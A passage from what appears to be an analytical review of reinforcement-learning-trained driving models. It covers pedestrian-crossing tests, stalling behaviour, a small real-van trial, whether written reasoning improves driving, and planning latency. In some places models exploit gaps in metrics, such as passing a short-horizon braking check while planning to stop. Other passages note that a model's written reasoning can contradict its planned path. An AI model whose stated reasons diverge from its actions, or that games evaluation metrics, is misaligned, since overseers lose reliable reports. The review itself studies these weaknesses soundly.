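The open-loop stage more than doubled AutoVLA's share of safe plans but also more than doubled its collisions. The open-loop test puts the car where the expert would be, already travelling at a safe speed, whereas AutoVLA has to reach that speed itself when it drives. A small bias towards speeding up, like the one Zhu and colleagues found, could explain the result, but Luo, Sheng and colleagues did not test for one.

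ReCogDrive's collisions fell after the same open-loop training, so gains can carry over. However, nearly half of its drives after that training ended with neither a pedestrian collision nor a safe passage. The closed-loop stage fixed most of these cases and reversed the damage to AutoVLA.

### Avoiding collisions by not driving

LAW had the best safety figures before any extra training. 96.7% of its plans avoided the pedestrian, and it hit no pedestrians in closed loop. But it covered only about 4% of the expert's distance and never completed a safe passage.

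Training eliminated most of the stalling, but some remained. After the open-loop stage, LAW still hit no pedestrians but passed safely in only 22.7% of drives. In the open-loop test, it planned to start moving again in only 22% of cases after the pedestrian had crossed.

Training can also create this problem. When the researchers removed the paired controls from ReCogDrive's training data, the share of its plans that avoid the pedestrian rose from 0.751 to 0.944. But its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and it reacted less to the pedestrian than before. The model had learned to brake indiscriminately because it was trained only on scenes in which someone steps out.

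The measure of needless braking barely reflected this problem. It rose only from 0.003 to 0.050, within the limit of 0.10 that the study used when choosing which version of a model to keep. The measure covers only the first half second of each plan, so a model can pass if it starts at a normal speed and plans to stop shortly afterwards. The problem showed up when the study measured progress over the whole plan.

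RL can produce the same behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also applied their repeated-planning RL to the released planner without first training it to imitate driving in the new city's data. Collisions fell from 4.4% to 0.7%, but stalls rose from 10.0% to 14.1%.

### Fifteen runs past a dummy

Luo, Sheng and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive on a Ford E-Transit van in an empty parking lot. They used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. The model controlled the van's speed, and a run counted as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake. Each version also drove five control runs without the dummy, all without incident.

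| ReCogDrive version | Safe passages | Speed when the dummy appears | Time to the crossing point | Speed reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.96 m/s |
| After the open-loop stage | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.71 m/s |
| After the closed-loop stage | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.77 m/s |

The last three columns are medians. As in simulation, the version after the open-loop stage did better mainly by approaching more slowly. None of the three versions brought the van to a full stop.

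With five runs each, these results are only suggestive. If the original and the open-loop version were equally good, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as one and four about 20% of the time, and a split as uneven as four and two about 50% of the time. The conditions may also have differed. The median speeds and times imply that the dummy appeared when the van was about 10 metres from the crossing point with the open-loop version, but about 8 metres away with the original. This difference may account for part of the extra time.

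The version trained in closed loop was the best in the simulator, so it is still surprising that it did not do best on the track. The researchers suggest that this training neglects the later points of each plan, because the simulator uses only the first, half a second ahead. Open-loop tests on simulated scenes partly support this explanation, since the share of ReCogDrive's plans that avoid the pedestrian fell from 0.765 to 0.534 after the closed-loop stage. But that stage still used the expert's complete plans as training targets. How the researchers chose the final version may matter more, because they ranked versions by closed-loop collisions, which depend only on the first point.

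Delay could have made this worse, because ReCogDrive needed about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan on the van. The first point was already out of date when the plan was ready, so the van would have depended on the later points, where this version was weaker. This problem can't appear in a simulator that waits for each plan.

The researchers tested AutoVLA and LAW only by computing plans from images recorded on the track. The share of AutoVLA's plans that avoided the dummy rose from 0.559 to 0.740 after the open-loop stage, but its progress in the control runs fell from 0.969 to 0.629. All of LAW's plans avoided the dummy, but the original version's plans covered about 2% of the expert's distance.

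### Other evidence from real vehicles

Published real-vehicle tests of RL-trained driving models are rare because they require a vehicle, safety drivers and permits. The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions HDP, which reports tests on real roads, and DriveAnchor and RAD-2, which report real-vehicle validation. HDP and DriveAnchor generate trajectories without a VLM. For Alpamayo-R1, the survey cites the response time, which shows that the model can plan quickly enough but not that it drives safely.

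*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a way to move a policy from CARLA to a real vehicle without RL on the road. The VLM guides the RL training of a separate policy, so the paper offers little evidence about VLMs that plan the drive themselves. However, it describes two obstacles that any simulator-trained model faces. First, a simulator can supply a complete and exact overhead view of the scene, which real sensors cannot. Second, a real car responds differently than a simulated one to the same steering or braking command because of its wheelbase, steering ratio, tyres and mechanical delays.

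Yang and colleagues point out that results from different papers are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics differ. Zhu and colleagues show that sensors alone can make a large difference. Converting the new car's camera images to look as if they came from the planner's original camera raised the planner's open-loop score from 0.623 to 0.691 with no further training, almost three times the gain from RL on single plans. On a five-camera vehicle, a released object detector had a precision score for vehicles of 0.041 out of 1, even with the correct camera calibration. Adjusting it for the new camera positions and frame rate raised this to 0.420. If one group's model beats another's on a different car, better camera matching could be the whole reason.

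### Telling careful driving from standing still

The table shows how four invented drivers would do in Luo, Sheng and colleagues' scenes, assuming the pedestrian appears early enough for a slow car to stop.

| Driver | Pedestrian steps out | Control without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | No collision | No progress |
| Slows near parked vehicles and brakes if someone appears | No collision | Good progress |
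| Slows near parked vehicles but never brakes further | Collision if the pedestrian is still in the way | Good progress |
| Keeps its speed throughout | Collision | Full progress |

On a test that counts only collisions, the driver that never moves scores as well as the best driver. Measuring progress in the control scenes separates them. The driver that only slows down is harder to detect, because it avoids every pedestrian who has crossed by the time it arrives. Detecting it requires a separate measure of what the car does after the pedestrian appears.

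To test the effect of RL, researchers would have to run the same model before and after RL training, on the same vehicle with the same controller. They would also need far more than five runs. If the true rates of safe passage were 40% and 80%, each version would need about 25 runs for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with a dummy and a parked van, but detecting smaller improvements would take hundreds of runs, so most of the comparison would have to happen in simulation.

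## Does reasoning in words make these models drive better?

Training a model to reason in words requires reasoning traces produced by people or larger models, and the car then has to wait while the model writes out its own reasoning. Developers accept these drawbacks mainly because they expect reasoning to help in rare scenes, where the model has few examples of human driving to imitate.

A worker at our roadworks might wave traffic past a red light. Driving logs may contain almost no such moments, but a language model has been trained on text about people directing traffic and might connect the gesture with "proceed slowly". *Alpamayo-R1* makes a similar argument. It adds that engineers can read the model's reasons, a monitor can check them before the car acts, and a grader can reward them during RL. Reading and checking the reasons is useful only if the text is truthful, which the tests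 with edited reasoning give good reason to doubt. Whether reasoning improves the driving is a separate question.

### NVIDIA's comparison

NVIDIA's researchers fine-tuned the same base model on the same recordings in three ways. One version outputs only a trajectory, one names a meta-action first, and one writes out its full reasoning first. The table gives the average distance over six seconds between the best of six plans and the human's path.

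| Test scenes | Model size | Trajectory only | Meta-action first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Ordinary, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Hard, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

In hard scenes, reasoning lowered the error by 0.126 metres, a reported improvement of 12%. For the same small model with a route, the improvement in ordinary scenes was about 5%, which fits the argument about rare scenes. But just over half of the gain in hard scenes came from naming the manoeuvre, which takes only a few words. A car also has to commit to one plan, whereas the error is measured on the best of six, chosen with hindsight.

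The researchers then ran the trajectory-only and reasoning versions in 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios. The trajectory-only version left the road in 17% ± 3 of drives, or about 13, compared with 11% ± 2, or about 8, for the reasoning version. If those margins are standard errors, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Close encounters, at 4% and 3%, were too rare to show a difference between the two versions.

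The average distance between events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 when the researchers excluded rear-end encounters. This is puzzling, because both versions of the score include leaving the road as an event, and that had become a third less common. The safety benefit in simulation is therefore less clear than it appears from the headline figures.

These models had been trained with SFT but not RL, so the comparison tests the effect of reasoning alone. It doesn't show whether reasoning still helps after RL.

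### After RL, the gap nearly closes

In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning affects PDMS on NAVSIM, both before and after RL. They trained InternVL3-8B, an open VLM with eight billion parameters, to plan four seconds ahead from a front-camera image. One version always reasons before it plans, and another never does.

| Training | Never reasons | Always reasons | Difference |
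|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.3 | 86.2 | 2.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 88.3 | 88.9 | 0.6 |

RL helped the version without reasoning more than the version with it, and the remaining gap between them is about the size of the variation between training runs that *NAVSIM* found for TransFuser. So on this benchmark, the model seems to have learned from rewards most of what it would otherwise have learned from the reasoning traces.

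The traces may also have helped after SFT because they contain extra information about the scene. They identify which road edges matter, using NAVSIM's map, and which road users are likely to cross the car's path. One example places a vehicle 40.37 metres ahead and one metre to the left. The version that never reasons got none of these labels, so part of the 2.9-point difference may come from the labels rather than from reasoning. A planner could also learn this information from bounding boxes or maps.

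*NoRD* supports the same conclusion. Its model writes no reasoning and uses about a third of the tokens, yet after RL it came within 3.5 points of AutoVLA on NAVSIM. It also beat AutoVLA on Waymo's data, though Poutine, which does reason, scored higher than both.

### A small policy that beat Alpamayo

NoRD still contains a language model, but in November 2026 KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presented a policy without one. The policy has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5. It learned by imitation from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with the 80,000 hours NVIDIA used for its models, and training took less than a day on eight graphics cards. It scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI is a research organisation that runs the AlpaSim challenge with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab,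 according to its *Making Progress Measurable* (2026).

KE:SAI put most of its effort into stopping the policy from taking shortcuts, such as extending the car's current speed instead of using the images. Training therefore has three stages:

- **Perception**: The network learns to recognise road users and the layout of the road, without knowing the car's speed.
- **Driving**: A planner that does know the speed learns to drive, without being told where to go.
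- **Following a route**: The planner receives points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so three quarters of the examples contain none and the planner still has to read the road.

The perception stage also lets engineers inspect the model without words. They can compare the boxes it draws around road users with the camera image, which is easier than checking a sentence about why the car slowed down.

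The comparison with Alpamayo is not entirely fair, because about seven of the 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. These are separate from the test scenes, but even a little training on them can adapt a policy to the simulator's cameras and streets. The advantage may be small, since NVIDIA built AlpaSim and trained Alpamayo on its own recordings.

Route points could matter more. They show the policy which way to go at a fork, and the released version of Alpamayo 1 takes no navigation input. In NVIDIA's table above, giving the small reasoning model a route cut its error in ordinary scenes from 0.955 to 0.794 metres, or 17%, a bigger improvement than reasoning gave in any row. If KE:SAI's policy had route points in AlpaSim and Alpamayo 1 had none, that difference alone could explain the lead over Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts instructions such as "turn left in 200m", so the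 route's effect on that comparison depends on whether the test supplied them.

### Which Alpamayo models had RL?

The result is also evidence about RL only if the models that lost were trained with it. Their names don't make this clear, because the *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes RL but the weights that NVIDIA released as Alpamayo 1 come from SFT only. A user called dedarrow tested the model in AlpaSim and found that its text would describe a nudge to the left around a parked car while the path curved right. The user suspected that the missing RL stage was the cause.

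| Release | Parameters | RL in the released model | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | None | Reasoning and a trajectory |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | Yes | Navigation instructions, questions from users |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | Yes | Cameras on all sides, meta-actions |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2 billion, plus an action expert | Yes, closed-loop | Runs in the car and reasons only when needed |

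NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) gives the status of version 1.5, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* gives the status of the Super model. The second announcement also introduces AlpaGym, software for training models with GRPO inside AlpaSim, where simulated drivers can react to the car.

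Alpamayo 1, which KE:SAI outperforms, was thus trained by imitation. KE:SAI also outperforms Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with RL, but nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how much RL improved that model. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), gives an AlpaSim score of 0.81 ± 0.01 on 910 scenarios but no score from before RL. For the gains from reasoning and RL, the card repeats the percentages in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, with a leftover note to update them for the larger model.

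KE:SAI's result therefore shows that a policy can do well in AlpaSim without language, and with far less data and computation. But KE:SAI and Alpamayo also differ in almost every other way, so the result doesn't show that Alpamayo would drive better without reasoning.

### DriveZero: RL without language or human trajectories

*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi's car division, gives up imitation of human drivers as well. It first trains a small teacher network by RL in simulated traffic. The teacher doesn't see images. It receives the exact positions of other road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights, so the simulator has nothing to render and can run up to 196,608 scenes at once on 96 graphics cards. The teacher starts with random weights and learns with PPO. Its reward at step $t$ is

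$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events such as a collision, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal, and the six $q$ values score safety, rule compliance and comfort from 0 to 1. These scores are multiplied together, as the gates in PDMS are. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's drives.

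With additional simulated training data, the camera planner scored a PDMS of 95.3, compared with 94.8 for human drivers and 91.1 for FocusDrive, one of the best VLMs on this benchmark. On the harder navhard scenes, the planner scored 57.1 and EponaV2 scored 52.0.

DriveZero depends on the benchmark and on people more than these scores suggest. Its planner proposes several trajectories, and the part that picks one learned from NAVSIM's own scoring rules, so the system was trained for the test, unlike the human drivers it is compared with. Human recordings also supply the starting scenes, and the goals during training are positions that the human driver later reached. DriveZero also learns a little from language indirectly, because its image encoder copies features from several large vision models, including SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text.

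The teacher's approach does not require Xiaomi's resources. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report open-source agents that match DriveZero's results on planning benchmarks. The agents learned only by driving against copies of themselves on CARLA's artificial maps.

DriveZero and KE:SAI's policy are strong evidence that driving well on benchmarks doesn't require a language model. They are weaker evidence that a car can do without one in situations such as a worker waving traffic past a red light. DriveZero's teacher never sees gestures, so it can't teach what they mean.

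### Reasoning only when needed

If reasoning helps mainly in hard scenes, a model could save time by skipping it in easier ones. AutoVLA's penalty on long reasoning had this effect and cut its average runtime by two thirds, but the penalty is the same in every scene.

*AdaThinkDrive* instead rewards the model for choosing the right mode. A program labels each training scene by whether the car is near the edge of the road and whether some object could affect its decision. Scenes with neither count as simple, and the rest count as challenging. For each scene, the policy samples 12 answers, some with reasoning and some without. In a simple scene, answers without reasoning earn a bonus of 1. The bonus moves to the answers with reasoning only if these meet all of the following conditions:

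- their average PDMS is higher than that of the other answers
- this average is above 0.9
- they outnumber the other answers

The rule is reversed in challenging scenes. It lets the policy's results correct a wrong label, which is useful because a scene that is hard early in training may become easy later.

The condition on numbers can reward worse driving. Suppose that in a scene labelled simple, seven answers reason and average a PDMS of 0.94, while five don't and average 0.85. The answers that reason get the bonus. If only five of the twelve had reasoned, with the same averages, the label would stand and the bonus would go to the answers without reasoning, even though their plans are worse on average. The bonus of 1 would outweigh the 0.09 difference in PDMS, so training would make the worse plans more likely.

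After training, the model reasoned in 96% of the most challenging scenes, those with both features, and skipped it in 84% of the simple ones. The starting labels in the reward are based on the same two features, so these figures show that the model learned to apply the rule, but not that it can tell when reasoning would help.

| Version after RL | PDMS | Average time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 88.3 | 0.68 s |
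| Always reasons | 88.9 | 0.86 s |
| Chooses | 90.3 | 0.74 s |

The version that chooses whether to reason is faster than the one that always reasons, and it scores higher than both comparison models. But part of its lead probably comes from earlier training on a large set of driving questions, which raised its score after SFT from 86.2 to 87.5. The always-reasoning SFT model has the same component scores as a model that skipped this step, so both comparison models probably skipped it too. The 1.3 points gained before RL could explain most of the final 1.4-point lead over the version that always reasons.

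In a cleaner test, removing only the bonus for choosing well lowers the score from 90.3 to 89.1. Each score comes from a single training run. Given how much TransFuser's score varies between runs, the 1.2-point difference is encouraging but not conclusive, though the time saving is more certain.

### Does the text help on the road or only in training?

Editing the text that a driving model has written barely changes its planned path, yet NVIDIA found that reasoning improves the path. Both can be true if learning to write explanations also trains the network to detect the relevant parts of the scene, and it then does so whether or not it writes anything.

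There is some evidence that training with reasoning improves driving even when the model answers without it. In simple scenes, *AdaThinkDrive*'s adaptive model scored 90.7 and the version that never reasons scored 88.5, although the adaptive model skipped reasoning in 84% of those scenes. If its answers without reasoning were no better than the other model's, it would have to score almost 14 points higher on average in the remaining 16% to produce that gap. The earlier training on driving questions probably explains part of the gap, but that would also be a benefit of using language in training. Similarly, a Drive-R1 model trained on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning planned more accurately than one trained on trajectories alone.

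Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* by removing parts of Alpamayo 1.5. They estimated how much removing each part of the language model would harm the written reasoning and the trajectory, and ranked the parts by each measure. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 of 36, then diverged. The early layers seem to support both tasks, mostly by processing the images, while later parts specialise.

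Their method keeps any part that matters for either purpose, and they compared it with methods that don't protect both. When they removed 24% of the whole model's parameters, the best of the other methods produced a model that drove about as well as theirs but scored much lower on questions about driving scenes. The model could evidently lose much of its ability to answer such questions and still drive. When they removed 30%, the models produced by the other methods drove much worse, and theirs was the only one whose reasoning had not collapsed.

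The drop at 30% pruning can be explained without assuming that driving needs reasoning. Alpamayo's action expert always takes the generated text as part of its input, so garbled text could disturb the plan even if good text adds little. Removing that many parameters may also have damaged features that reasoning and driving share. Kim and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the pruned models correct reasoning from the full model and seeing whether their driving recovers.

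If most of the benefit of reasoning in words comes from training, the model doesn't have to generate that reasoning while the car is driving. NVIDIA suggests a version of this in its announcement of Alpamayo 1.5, using the large model offline to teach smaller models that run in the car.

### What a delay costs on the road

At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres every 100 milliseconds. While the model computes a new plan, the car follows the old one, which can be unsafe if conditions on the road have changed.

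*Alpamayo-R1* reports that producing one plan takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, including 70 milliseconds to write 40 tokens of reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in those 70 milliseconds. At the same rate, 400 tokens of reasoning would take 700 milliseconds, during which the car would travel almost ten metres.

| Model and computer | Time per plan | Distance at 50 km/h |
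|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 in the paper, no reasoning, workstation card | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 in the paper, 40 tokens, workstation card | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Released Alpamayo 1, workstation card | 704 ms | 9.8 m |
| Released Alpamayo 1 with FlashDrive, workstation card | 155 ms | 2.2 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, in-car computer | 160–190 ms | 2.2–2.6 m |

The figures for the released Alpamayo 1 come from z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, a page for a version that runs with the FlashDrive software. Without FlashDrive, the released model takes seven times as long as the 99 milliseconds reported in the paper, on the same type of card.

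Suppose a worker steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². Braking to a stop takes 16 metres. With a delay of 99 milliseconds before braking, the car stops with more than two metres to spare. With a delay of 704 milliseconds, it has about ten metres left to brake in and hits the worker at 30 km/h.

Production cars do not carry workstation cards. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. An automatically generated summary on that page gives a latency of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory, well above the 100-millisecond limit used in NVIDIA's earlier paper, even though the model is smaller and reasons only when needed.

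NVIDIA also reports that closed-loop RL improved the Edge model's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. This supports training models on the consequences of their own driving, but it doesn't show whether reasoning in words helps, because NVIDIA wasn't comparing versions with and without reasoning.

Adaptive reasoning lowers a model's average delay, but the average doesn't show whether the model responds fast enough to be safe. A model that has learned well when to reason will do so in hard scenes, such as those where a pedestrian might step out, and there it is as slow as a model that always reasons. Developers who want to show that such a model is fast enough should publish its delay in hard scenes and its longest delays alongside the average.

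### Rare scenes, equal data and equal latency

People who disagree about reasoning mostly point to different tests. Supporters can fairly object that its value is hard to see on ordinary benchmarks. If reasoning raised the score by 10 points in 2% of scenes and did nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise. A fair test has to consist of many rare scenes. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop in off-road drives from 17% to 11%, researchers would need about 520 independent scenarios for each model. AlpaSim now has more than 900, but confirming a drop in close encounters from 4% to 3% would take over 5,000.

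Sceptics can object that the reasoning model usually learns from more information than the model without reasoning, because its traces contain human or machine judgements about what matters in a scene. NVIDIA's meta-action version made the data more equal and closed about half of the gap in hard scenes. A stricter test would also mark the causes of each decision on the images for the model without reasoning, for example by drawing a box around the barricades that made the driver nudge right.

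In a comparison, the model without reasoning should also get the same amount of time. In the 70 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 spends writing its reasoning, its action expert could generate about eight more trajectories, and a scorer could choose among them. *DriveZero* tested a similar idea with its teacher, which samples several actions, simulates a few steps of each, and switches from its usual choice only if another looks clearly better. This raised the teacher's average score on nuPlan's closed-loop tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The gain is small, and the teacher has exact data about the traffic, but the result shows that a model can spend extra time on a decision without reasoning in words.

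NVIDIA's experiment comes closest to testing whether reasoning in words improves driving, because the versions with and without reasoning learned from the same recordings and the researchers tested both on hard scenes. But the version that reasoned also had more labels and more than three times as long to plan.
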